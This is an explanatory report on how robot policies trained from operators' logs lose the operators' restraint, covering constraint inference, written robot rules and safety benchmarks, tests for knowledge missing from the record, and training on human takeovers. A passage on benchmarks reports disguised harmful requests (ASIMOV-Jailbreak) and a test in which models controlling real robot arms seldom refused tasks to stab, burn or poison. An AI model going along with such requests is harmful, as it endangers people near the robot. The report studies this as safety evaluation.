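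That confidence depends on having the costs right. If the corridor is so dark that operators dislike steering through it, its true cost to them might be 8. There would then be an 83 per cent chance that they took the long way on all ten trips, even without a prohibition. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally assume that the reward is known. The difference matters when the long way is blocked, because a robot should then use a corridor that operators merely disliked but wait outside one that was forbidden.

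Data preparation can also create a false prohibition. If the robot often got stuck in the corridor and the developer deleted the failed trips, the remaining log would look as if nobody was allowed in.

### Searching for the forbidden places

A real machine has far more than one possible prohibition. Scobee and Sastry consider bans on being in a certain place, on taking a certain action, and on anything with a certain feature, such as exceeding a speed. Their method adds bans one at a time:

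1. Calculate how often operators would break each possible ban if nothing were forbidden.
2. Discard every ban that any recorded trip breaks.
3. Adopt the remaining ban that rules out the largest share of the expected trips.
4. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when another ban would hardly improve the match between the expected trips and the recorded ones.

The stopping rule is essential because forbidding everything operators never did would always fit the log best. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar safeguard that penalises large sets of constraints.

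In the first test, simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid. From 100 demonstrations, the method recovered bans of all three kinds, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever do that. This weakness matters for restraint in particular, because a cloned policy makes mistakes its operators never made and so may attempt things they avoided without visible effort. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, many of the bans the method adopted were false.

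In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares. They had already estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly located the obstacle in the middle of the room. It did not mark every square the obstacle covered as forbidden, though the squares it did mark made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

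Recording people before and after a change helps get the costs right. A shop could have operators drive the robot after closing and again during the day, then compare the routes. But the obstacle was there for all the recorded trips, whereas most reasons for restraint come and go.

### A corridor that is sometimes closed

Now suppose a supervisor sometimes closes the corridor and announces each closure by radio, which the log does not record. In ten trips, the operator uses the corridor seven times and goes the long way during three closures. The table shows the probability of that exact sequence of trips under three possible rules.

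| Rule | Probability of the ten trips |
|---|---|
| No prohibition | 0.0007 |
| Corridor always forbidden | 0 |
| Corridor forbidden during announced closures | 0.41 |

One trip through the corridor is enough to rule out a standing prohibition. The real rule fits the trips about 590 times better than no rule, but the method can test it only if the log shows when the corridor was closed. Without those times, the developer has little reason to suspect a rule, because an unrestricted operator would have about an 11 per cent chance of taking the long way on at least three of ten trips.

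In a longer log of 100 trips, 30 detours would stand out, because an unrestricted operator would make about 12. The developer would then know that something had influenced the operator, but not what. If the closures followed a timetable, the developer might find the pattern in the timestamps, but if they were irregular, the radio would be another case of unobserved context, like the voice behind the door.

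If the corridor is forbidden at all times but one operator in a hurry cuts through it once, the method again rules out the prohibition. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this problem and suggest that future methods should tolerate occasional violations.

The obvious way to do that is to raise the corridor's path cost instead of forbidding its use. This works for the hurried operator but handles the closures badly. To match seven corridor trips in ten, the cost would have to be about 3.2 instead of 2. A robot that chose its path by the same formula would then use the corridor on 70 per cent of its trips, whether the corridor was open or closed.

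### Later methods

Later research has relaxed several of these assumptions. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) give each action a value that combines its expected reward with an estimate of how safe the resulting situation is. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, can therefore weigh caution against a high-reward path that might include unsafe steps. It still requires safe demonstrations and a reward the learner can observe.

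Another approach finds constraints by letting a learner break them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates between training a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint and training a classifier to distinguish the situations the policy reaches from those the expert reached. The classifier then becomes the new constraint. In the first corridor example, the learner would start by using the corridor, the classifier would mark it as forbidden, and the learner would switch to the long way. When the expert uses the corridor seven times in ten, the classifier can't distinguish the learner's trips through it from the expert's unless its inputs include the closures.

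*ILCL* (2025) comes closest to the case of the closed corridor because it learns rules about the order and timing of events. Such a rule might forbid entering between one announcement and the next. *ILCL* reports transferring the learned constraints to 18 new environments across three tasks and generating 1,000 runs from each resulting policy. But the researchers gave every method they compared the features that the true constraints depended on, which for the corridor would mean supplying the announcements. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can find the rule when the data include the relevant facts, which operators' logs often lack.

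Some of the doubt about a constraint comes from having too few demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) warns that existing methods may need a great many, and proposes learning constraints actively by choosing informative demonstrations to request. A developer could ask an operator to start at the mouth of the corridor, where the detour is longest and a refusal to enter would reveal the most. If the corridor were open that day, the demonstration would be misleading, although the operator might mention the radio.

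### Rules in ordinary language

The supervisor could also write the rule down, though until recently a written rule was of little use to a robot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that roboticists in 2009 dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because they were in English and nobody could program a robot with English rules. Language models can now read such rules. The Google DeepMind team puts a list of them, which it calls a constitution, at the start of the model's prompt.

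Writing every rule by hand would take too long, so the team generates most of them:

1. Pick a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks.
2. Have a vision-language model suggest a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and have an image generator draw it.
3. Have the vision-language model invent several contexts for the new image and, for each one, write desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions.
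4. Have it write rules that would prevent the undesirable ones, and assemble these rules into constitutions.

The contexts matter because the same action can be right in one and wrong in another. Picking up a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing a table. The team also draws on hospital reports of injuries.

The same process produces the questions in the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise undesirable instructions. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model identifies the rule this would break and proposes turning off the stove first. With the best generated constitution, models agreed with people's judgments 84.3 per cent of the time, more than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. Automatic amendments, which tend to make rules more general, raised agreement under one generated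 constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

People labelled 1,140 of the test items but none of the training material, which covers more than 500,000 contexts, so the generated rules mostly reflect a model's predictions of what could go wrong. These rules probably cover knives and hot stoves well, but they would not include the shop manager's rule about the after-school crowd, which no picture of an aisle would suggest. Sermanet and colleagues expect people to adapt the rules to local conditions and do not propose one constitution for every robot.

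### How well models keep to the rules

Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark three times. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and tests whether a model can identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, and whether it respects a particular robot's limits, such as the weight it can lift. ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026, for models that plan a task and pass the movements to another model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

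The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared on 10 November 2026 and contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner released in July.

Models have improved quickly on simpler tests too. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces Google DeepMind's results for following safety instructions and for detecting people within a metre.

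| Model | Safety instructions | People within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the newer planner stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This behaviour came from an instruction, so no operator had to supply an example of waiting. Idle-frame removal deletes such waiting from demonstrations.

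*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a less encouraging test, RoboHarm, in which three models controlled pairs of real robot arms and received five openly hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task. RoboHarm and ASIMOV-Jailbreak tested different models, so their results don't conflict, but they suggest that high scores on written questions may not carry over to a model that is moving an arm.

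Rules also tend to be easier to test when they need little judgment. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested whether four language models would follow five safety rules for directing a humanoid robot near people. The 40 sessions were run in text, with a preliminary repeat in simulation, and tests on a physical robot are still to come. All five rules were numerical thresholds. The study deferred rules that depend on context, such as not handing someone a tool blade first, and much of an operator's restraint depends on context in this way.

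The effect of a rule also depends on which part of the system receives it. The model that produces the movements may not respond to it. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, in a simulated scene with ten possible tasks. Negating an instruction had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. Jang and colleagues similarly found that telling policies not to move did not stop them.

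A planner can interpret a rule correctly and still send a faulty step to the robot. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compared two planners with the same prompt, one of which had a check that could block a step before the robot acted. Without the check, 23 per cent of faulty steps went ahead, compared with none when it was in place. The system with the check also blocked all eight faults that the researchers introduced, without blocking anything it should have allowed. Eight faults is a small sample, but the comparison is clean because the planners differed only in the check.

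### Facts the robot does not sense

None of this helps if the robot cannot tell when a rule applies. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a person with a nut allergy must not be served peanuts. A robot could know this rule and still serve the peanuts, because it cannot see an allergy. The benchmark's questions usually avoid this problem by describing the situation in words, but in a real kitchen someone has to tell the robot who has the allergy. Objects in plain view can also be hard to judge. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) notes that a model has to judge their physical properties "purely from visual cues", and a box of books can look like a box of pillows.

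The models controlling a robot may also receive different inputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists audio among the planner's inputs, so the planner could in principle detect a closure announced over a loudspeaker. The company's on-robot model takes only text, images and the robot's joint readings, according to the technology site gmagazine. If that model runs without the planner, it cannot apply a rule about announcements unless something else turns them into text. Utomo reports that the planner's streaming service accepts one image per second, so a robot moving at half a metre per second could travel half a metre before the next image showed a person in its way. Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the planner for safety-critical work.

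One advantage of a written rule over an inferred one is that people can read it and notice what is missing. An engineer who reads "do not enter the corridor during announced closures" will ask how the robot will hear the announcements. The same engineer could study the log of seven corridor trips and three detours without thinking of the radio.

The rule can also specify what to do when the robot doesn't know the relevant fact, such as taking the long way if it can't tell whether the corridor is open. If the corridor is closed on three trips in ten, a robot that knows about the closures has an average cost of 2.6 per trip, while one that always takes the detour has a cost of 4. The supervisor can decide whether never entering a closed corridor is worth the extra 1.4, or whether to buy the robot a radio instead. The shop manager's rule, "Stay switched off between three and four on school days,"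 needs only a clock and a calendar.

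## A hospital triage test for knowledge missing from the record

Operators act on some cues that are missing from written rules because nobody has thought to mention them, such as a sound in a headset. A developer who reads the logs later may not realise that a cue is missing. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical test that can reveal such hidden knowledge from stored data alone, and tries it on the decisions of emergency-room doctors.

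An expert can be less accurate than a program and still know something missing from the program's inputs, so the simpler test of comparing their accuracy can give the wrong answer. Alur and colleagues simulated a case in which the outcome depends on a recorded factor, an unrecorded factor and chance. The program uses the recorded factor precisely, while the expert sees both factors but notices only whether each is above or below average. The expert's average squared error was twice the program's (2.67 against 1.33), yet their test detected the expert's extra information in 94 of 100 simulated datasets. When they added the unrecorded factor to the program's inputs, leaving the expert with no extra information, the test raised a false alarm in only 3 of 100.

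### Swapping decisions between matched cases

The test tries to refute a null hypothesis. Write X for the recorded inputs, D for the expert's decision and Y for the outcome. The null hypothesis is:

Y is independent of D, given X

This means that anyone who knows the recorded inputs would learn nothing more about the outcome from the expert's decision. If two patients have identical records and a doctor admits one and sends the other home, the admitted patient is no more likely to turn out seriously ill. The procedure has four steps:

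1. Pair cases whose recorded inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the resulting dataset.
4. Repeat many times, and work out how often a shuffled dataset has as few wrong decisions as the real one.

The test doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks. If the null hypothesis is true, the two decisions in a pair are interchangeable, and the real data should look like one more shuffle. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost every shuffle does, the expert was probably using something outside the recorded inputs.

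Most swaps don't change the number of right decisions. A swap changes it only when the expert decided differently in the two cases and the outcomes also differed. Such a swap turns two right decisions into two wrong ones, or the reverse.

### Doctors and a risk score

The study covers 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

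Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have one of three bad outcomes: needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning with bleeding within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients had one of these outcomes. The table compares the doctors with two rules based on the score.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
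|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital that judged only by accuracy would replace the doctors with the last rule, and would then send home 27 per cent of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. The doctors sent home about 1 per cent of them. Their accuracy was low mostly because they admitted people who turned out not to need admission.

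The test then swapped the doctors' decisions between patients with identical inputs to the score. Among 1,000 such pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse, 2 made them better, and 956 made no difference. Under the null hypothesis, each of the 44 swaps that mattered was equally likely to help or hurt, so the chance of a split at least this favourable to the doctors is about one in 18 billion. The result holds however one weighs the two kinds of error, because each of those 44 swaps either added one missed patient and one needless admission or removed one of each.

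The test does not show what the doctors knew. They may, for example, have asked about blood-thinning medicine, which can make bleeding worse. The score does not include it, and a patient's health record may not mention it. But some of the doctors' information may have been elsewhere in the hospital's records, since the test used only the score's nine inputs.

### From patients to pauses

For a teleoperation log, X would be the recorded observation, D whether the operator held back, and Y whether a hazard was present. In an invented example, a robot crosses a loading bay where forklifts sometimes come out from behind stacked pallets. As in the doorway example, the operator can hear them coming, but the log contains no sound and every approach looks the same. Here is what happened on 1,000 approaches:

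| Operator's decision | Forklift coming | No forklift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Went | 2 | 973 | 975 |

If the developer pairs these approaches at random, about 17 pairs will contain a justified wait and a safe crossing. Swapping the decisions in those pairs makes both wrong, and a swap will almost certainly not help in any other pair. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of a 17-to-0 split is about 1 in 131,000, so the developer should look for a missing cue.

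Running the test twice, once with the policy's inputs and once with the full log, could help locate the missing cue. If the operator's decisions add information to the policy's inputs but not to the full log, the cue may be in a channel that the policy doesn't use, such as wrist force. If they add information to the full log as well, the cue was probably never recorded.

Without the forklift column, the 25 waits would not be evidence of knowledge missing from the record. An operator might have paused 25 times to sneeze, answer a colleague or let a frozen video feed recover. No policy could predict those pauses from the images either, but they would be unrelated to forklifts, and swaps would help about as often as they hurt.

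As an example of such noise, Alur and colleagues cite judges who gave young offenders longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. The losses influenced the sentences and presumably appeared nowhere in the case files, but they gave no information about the offenders.

Standard checks on logged decisions may not reveal hidden influences of this kind. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows formally that existing diagnostics for logs of automated recommendations cannot detect them. The developer needs the hazard record to separate an operator's informed waits from arbitrary ones.

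### The harm that waiting prevents

That record is hard to get because a successful wait prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Suppose the developer uses collisions as the outcome instead of forklifts. All 25 waits then look needless because no collision followed them. If one of the two badly timed crossings ended in a collision, that crossing would count against the operator in every pair with a wait. No pair could count in the operator's favour, so a careful operator would look no better than someone guessing, and possibly worse.

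Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is harder when the decision-maker knew more than the record shows. The data may then give only a range of possible answers.

The hospital study eased the problem in two ways. Emergency-room doctors decided whom to admit, but a gastrointestinal specialist usually decided later whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, so admission alone did not settle the outcome. For patients who went home, the researchers could check whether they came back, but only to the same hospital system.

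Some of the problem remains, because only admitted patients could receive urgent treatment in hospital, and so only they could have that kind of bad outcome. If a specialist treated a bleed that would have stopped by itself, the admission would count as correct, but so would sending the same patient home. This could explain part of the 42-to-2 split. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

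A robot's log can have the same bias. If the robot waits at the loading bay, its camera may record a forklift driving past a few seconds later, but if it goes, it may leave before the forklift appears. The developer would then find the forklifts that the operator avoided but miss some that the operator failed to notice. A fixed camera in the bay, or the forklifts' position logs, would record the forklift whether the robot waited or went. The matching must still use only what the robot had recorded before the operator decided.

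In road tests, a safety driver in the car can act as a witness. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainee remote drivers over about 14,300 kilometres in Las Vegas and classified 183 safety-driver interventions from video. They included only cases in which the remote driver had failed to react properly, so the data shows where restraint was missing. A test for unrecorded knowledge would also require the safety driver to report hazards that the remote driver handled well.

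Another option is to simulate what would have happened without the restraint. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) studied Waymo cars that covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, they simulated the next few seconds as if the car had kept driving itself. Contact occurred in 29 of these simulations, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so this low rate does not mean that operators were usually too cautious.

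Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The simulations have a more basic limit for hidden knowledge, because the simulated car responds to recorded sensor data. If an operator stopped after hearing a voice behind a fence and nobody came into view, the simulation contains no person to hit.

Newer systems can generate video of what would have followed a different action, but they may leave out a hazard even when a camera recorded it later. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, using 186 cases from a driving simulator that could rerun each scene to show what would have happened. In a typical case, a car emerged from a side street after the alternative action began.

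Given only the earlier footage, the systems often generated a plausible street with no such car. Their average scores were between 0.24 and 0.38, where 0 means the event is missing and 1 means the video matches the true rerun. The averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 when the researchers also supplied the later footage. The predictions covered only one second, and other road users did not react to the changed action. To simulate a longer wait, the systems would also have to predict what everyone else would have done.

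### Estimates when the outcome is missing

If nobody recorded what was behind the pallets during the waits, other operators' decisions may provide some evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the idea that a missing outcome might have been observed if someone else had handled the case. Suppose a company assigns operators to approaches at random, and a bold operator crosses where a cautious one would have waited. The bold operator's crossings then give some information about how often the cautious operator's waits were justified. This works only if the operators differ enough, and it requires someone to take the risks that the cautious operator avoided.

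The developer can also calculate a range for the number of forklifts that a policy that always goes would meet. In the loading bay, the log shows 2 forklifts during the 975 crossings. If the developer has no way to know whether a forklift came during any of the 25 waits, the range for the same approaches is 2 to 27.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to narrow such a range by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden information affected the decisions and outcomes. In a simple version, the developer might assume that a forklift was at least as likely during a wait as during a crossing, but at most 100 times as likely. The range becomes 2 to about 7. The true number, 20, is outside this range because a forklift was about 350 times as likely during a wait. A narrow range is reassuring only if the developer has good reason to assume the limit, and an operator with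 excellent hearing can easily push the true ratio past it.

### Matching moments in video

The hospital researchers could find 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values because the score reduces each patient to nine coarse values. Two camera frames from a working robot are almost never identical. If two frames are paired but only one shows a forklift's shadow, the operator may have waited because of the shadow. The test could then wrongly indicate hidden knowledge, even though the cue was in the video.

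Poor matches can make the test unreliable. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with just three continuous inputs and an expert who had no hidden information. When they forced all the cases into 250 pairs, the test wrongly detected hidden information every time. They warn that the method does not naturally extend to data with many dimensions, which includes video.

To get around this, the developer can train a model to estimate the chance of a hazard from the recorded video, then pair moments with the same estimate. Alur and colleagues did something similar when they paired patients by their total score instead of the nine inputs, and the result hardly changed, with 36 swaps making the decisions worse and 3 making them better. But this version tests only whether the operator knew more than the model. If the model cannot recognise a forklift's shadow, an operator who can will appear to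 know something the video doesn't show. The developer should therefore try a better model before concluding that a microphone is missing.

Alur and colleagues also suggest a comparison that doesn't need pairs. The developer trains one model to predict hazards from the video and another to predict them from the video plus the operator's decision. If the second model predicts better on new data, the decision probably adds information. This comparison suits video better, but most learning methods don't provide an error probability as easy to interpret.

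Getting enough data may be a bigger problem than the matching. In a simulation where the recorded inputs were useless and the two outcomes in every pair differed, the test needed 1,200 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an expert who got about 60 per cent of the pairs right. With 200 cases, the expert had to get about 75 per cent right for the same chance of detection. Real hazards would produce such pairs much less often. If a forklift appeared on only one approach in 1,000, the developer would need about 44,000 approaches to get 44 informative pairs like those in the hospital study, even if the operator never missed a forklift.

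Adding frames does not solve this, because a two-second wait recorded at 30 frames per second is still one decision. Counting it as 60 would make weak evidence look overwhelming. A test may also find nothing because it included too few hazards.

### The closest tests on driving data

No published study appears to apply this test, or any other direct test for hidden knowledge, to stored robot or driving logs. Robot researchers have shown that operators use cues their robots lack, as in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), but they did so by collecting new demonstrations, an approach the next section covers.

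The closest work on driving, *People as Sensors* (2017), treats other people's behaviour as a source of information. In its example, another driver can see a pedestrian whom a self-driving car cannot. If that driver slows down, the car can infer that someone may be in the hidden area. The paper models this behaviour using data collected from people in a driving simulator.

*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) extends the idea to several drivers. Its model divides the road into a grid and learns to use each visible driver's movements to estimate which hidden squares are occupied. It is trained on a record of what was really ahead of each driver.

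This work assumes that other drivers know something the car doesn't, and uses that knowledge. With the same data, a developer could test whether other drivers' caution carries information beyond the car's own view. X would be that view, D whether the other driver slowed down, and Y whether the hidden area was occupied. The training data already contains an independent record of the hazard, which is usually the hardest part to obtain. The developer would still need separate hazard records for the logs of the company's own operators.

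### When extra knowledge changes the action

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that an expert's extra knowledge is valuable only if it changes what the program should do, so even clear evidence of hidden knowledge may not matter in practice. If a program would wait anyway, an operator who knows for certain that a forklift is coming adds nothing to that decision.

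They measure this with boundary regret, which is the expected loss from keeping the program's original choice after hearing from the expert. Let a be the action that looks best from the recorded inputs alone, and let b′ be the probabilities after taking the expert's information into account. Then:

boundary regret = (expected reward of the best action under b′) − (expected reward of action a under b′)

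If action a is still the best, boundary regret is zero. Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the expert.

The loading bay example shows how much depends on the loss assigned to each mistake. The chance of a forklift is 2 per cent from the cameras alone, 72 per cent if the operator hears one, and about 0.2 per cent if the operator hears nothing. Suppose a needless wait has a loss of 1, a justified wait has no loss, and going when a forklift is coming has a loss of C. Going is then the better choice only if the chance of a forklift is below 1 / (1 + C). The table assumes that the operator waits on hearing a forklift and goes otherwise.

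| Cost of going when a forklift is coming | Best action from cameras alone | If the operator hears a forklift | If the operator hears nothing | Value of the operator's hearing per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Go | Go | Go | 0 |
| 4 | Go | Wait | Go | 65 |
| 99 | Wait | Wait | Go | 775 |
| 999 | Wait | Wait | Wait | 0 |

The operator knows the same thing in every row, and the expertise test would give the same result each time. At a cost of 4, hearing a forklift prevents bad crossings. At 99, a robot that cannot hear should always wait, so hearing is useful because it lets the operator know when it's safe to go. At 999, the operator should wait even after hearing nothing.

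Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in radiology. They compared an AI model with five radiologists who had each judged 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. For each radiologist and condition, they took the 10% of cases where the model and the radiologist disagreed most, then calculated how often the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value for the decision.

| Relative cost of errors | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
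|---|---|
| False alarms and missed disease cost the same | 11.2% |
| Missed disease costs five times as much | 28.3% |
| False alarms cost five times as much | 97.4% |

In the last case, acting is worthwhile only if the probability of disease exceeds five in six. The model's estimates were seldom near that level, so even a strong disagreement rarely changed the decision. For a robot near people, the second row, where most of the strong disagreements still mattered, is usually the better comparison, because missing a hazard tends to be worse than waiting needlessly. However, an injury can be far more than five times as bad as a delay, and the loading bay example shows that the extra knowledge can become worthless again when the possible harm is very severe.

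These are estimates, and the correct answer for each X-ray was the majority view of the other four radiologists, not a later diagnosis. Boundary regret is also sensitive to errors in a program's probabilities. In one simulated test, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the program's estimated odds by about 2.7. The expert's information then appeared to have some value in about half of the cases where it had none.

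Boundary regret is also hard to apply to cloned policies because it assumes a program that weighs the possible losses and picks the best action. In the loading bay, a clone that takes the operator's most common action always goes. With the loss set at 99 per forklift, this clone loses 1,980 per 1,000 approaches, compared with 205 for the operator and 980 for a robot that always waits. Of the clone's extra 1,775 over the operator, 775 comes from not hearing the forklifts and 1,000 from copying the operator's usual action without the information that made it reasonable.

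A developer can recover that 1,000 by making the robot wait whenever it cannot rule out a forklift, even without knowing what the operator heard. To recover the other 775, the robot needs the missing information. Shah and colleagues point out that boundary regret can measure the value of any source of information, including an extra test or a second opinion. With the cost set at 99, a microphone that let the robot hear as well as the operator would be worth up to 775 per 1,000 approaches. With the cost set at 999, it would be worth nothing, and the developer would do better to put a camera on the far side of the pallets.

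## Human takeovers and operators limited to the robot's sensors

The tests on stored data need a separate record of hazards, which most logs lack. Developers can instead collect new evidence by running the trained policy while a person watches and takes over when necessary, or by staging hazards and controlling what operators see and hear.

### How Sirius weights takeovers

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system that keeps training a robot arm while it works. A person first demonstrates the task, and the arm learns a policy from the demonstrations. The policy then runs under the person's supervision. Whenever it does something wrong, or seems about to, the person takes over with a hand controller and later hands control back.

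Sirius sorts the recorded moments into four classes and sets each class's share of the training. A moment's weight is its class's share of the training divided by that class's share of the recording. The table applies this rule to an invented recording of 10,000 moments.

| Class | Moments recorded | Share of training | Weight of each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 1 |
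| Policy in control | 7,000 | 30% | 0.43 |
| Last two seconds before a takeover | 400 | 0% | 0 |
| Person in control after a takeover | 600 | 50% | 8.3 |

The last two seconds before a takeover, which was the operator's average reaction time, get no weight in training because the policy was probably already making the mistake that prompted the takeover. The policy therefore doesn't learn to copy its actions from those seconds, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either.

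The team tested Sirius on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool) and two real ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod). After three rounds of work and retraining, it beat the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on the real arm. In simulation, success was highest when takeovers made up half the training. Each task had only one operator, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this person's skill and tolerance for risk could have affected the results.

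The extra weight could help preserve restraint, which is rare in most logs. If the person takes over to hold the arm still while a shopper's hand is in the way, each moment of that wait counts more than eight times as much as it would in plain cloning. However, the training data contains only attempts that eventually succeeded, so it would omit a takeover that ended with the person abandoning the task.

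Weighting also cannot supply a missing cue. Suppose a supervisor with an audio link watches a policy approach the 1,000 closed doors from the earlier example and takes over to wait at the 100 with someone behind them. If each approach counts as one decision and there are no other demonstrations, the weighting makes waits and entries each half of the training. The images are identical, so the new policy waits at random half the time and still enters at about 50 of the 100 doors with someone behind them.

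### Corrections in newer systems

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model on its own attempts and on people's corrections. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The system uses these estimates to label actions "positive" or "negative", but it always labels human corrections positive. The model learns from these labels to produce positive actions on request.

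Each of the two training rounds for assembling cardboard boxes used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved failures in folding varied laundry and making espresso. Not every gain required corrections, since the robot folded T-shirts and shorts 50 per cent faster after two rounds without any.

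The positive label matters for restraint because the scoring rule penalizes waiting. The robot loses one point for every step until it succeeds, and it acts 50 times a second, so it loses 100 points during a two-second wait. The system may therefore label a wait negative when the policy chooses it, but labels it positive when a person takes over and waits, however many points are lost. It also gives a positive label to the actions of a person who takes over out of impatience. Amin and colleagues accept that takeovers are disruptive and that even experts' corrections vary in quality.

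*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a policy shared by up to 96 robots. Takeovers contribute only to its early training, and several filters apply to them:

- The system discards the start of each takeover, partly to remove "hesitation".
- It normally uses an example only if the person stayed in control for a full second afterwards.
- It keeps only successful attempts.
- In each training batch, it ignores the examples that the policy predicts worst.

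Each filter has a sensible purpose, but together they could remove much of an operator's restraint from the training data. A half-second stop in the middle of an attempt would leave no usable example. A policy would also predict an unexpected stop badly, and the paper acknowledges that a large prediction error does not prove the operator wrong.

After this stage, the robots learn without human corrections. When an attempt fails, the system finds similar moments in successful attempts and trains on those more often. This raised the success rate for packaging phones from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. People still label the outcomes and reset the scene, but they no longer show the robots when to hold back.

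Other systems reduce the supervisor's role in deciding when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an agent to choose when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person as backup. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), the robot asks for help, and a late takeover makes it ask sooner next time. This saves the supervisor's attention, but a system that relies on the robot's own cameras can't detect someone talking behind a closed door, so the conversation wouldn't prompt it to call for help.

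### Why people take over, and when they don't

A takeover is evidence that the person thought the policy should not go on as it was, but it doesn't show that the policy should have been more careful. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The policy's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed.

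Such a takeover can be the opposite of restraint. If a robot is standing still because a shopper's hand is at the shelf, a supervisor who has just looked up from another screen may think it is stuck and move it forward. Sirius would then discard the last two seconds of correct waiting and give extra weight to the supervisor's mistake. The tasks in the study gave people little reason to intervene for anyone's safety, so the study doesn't show how common this would be in a shop.

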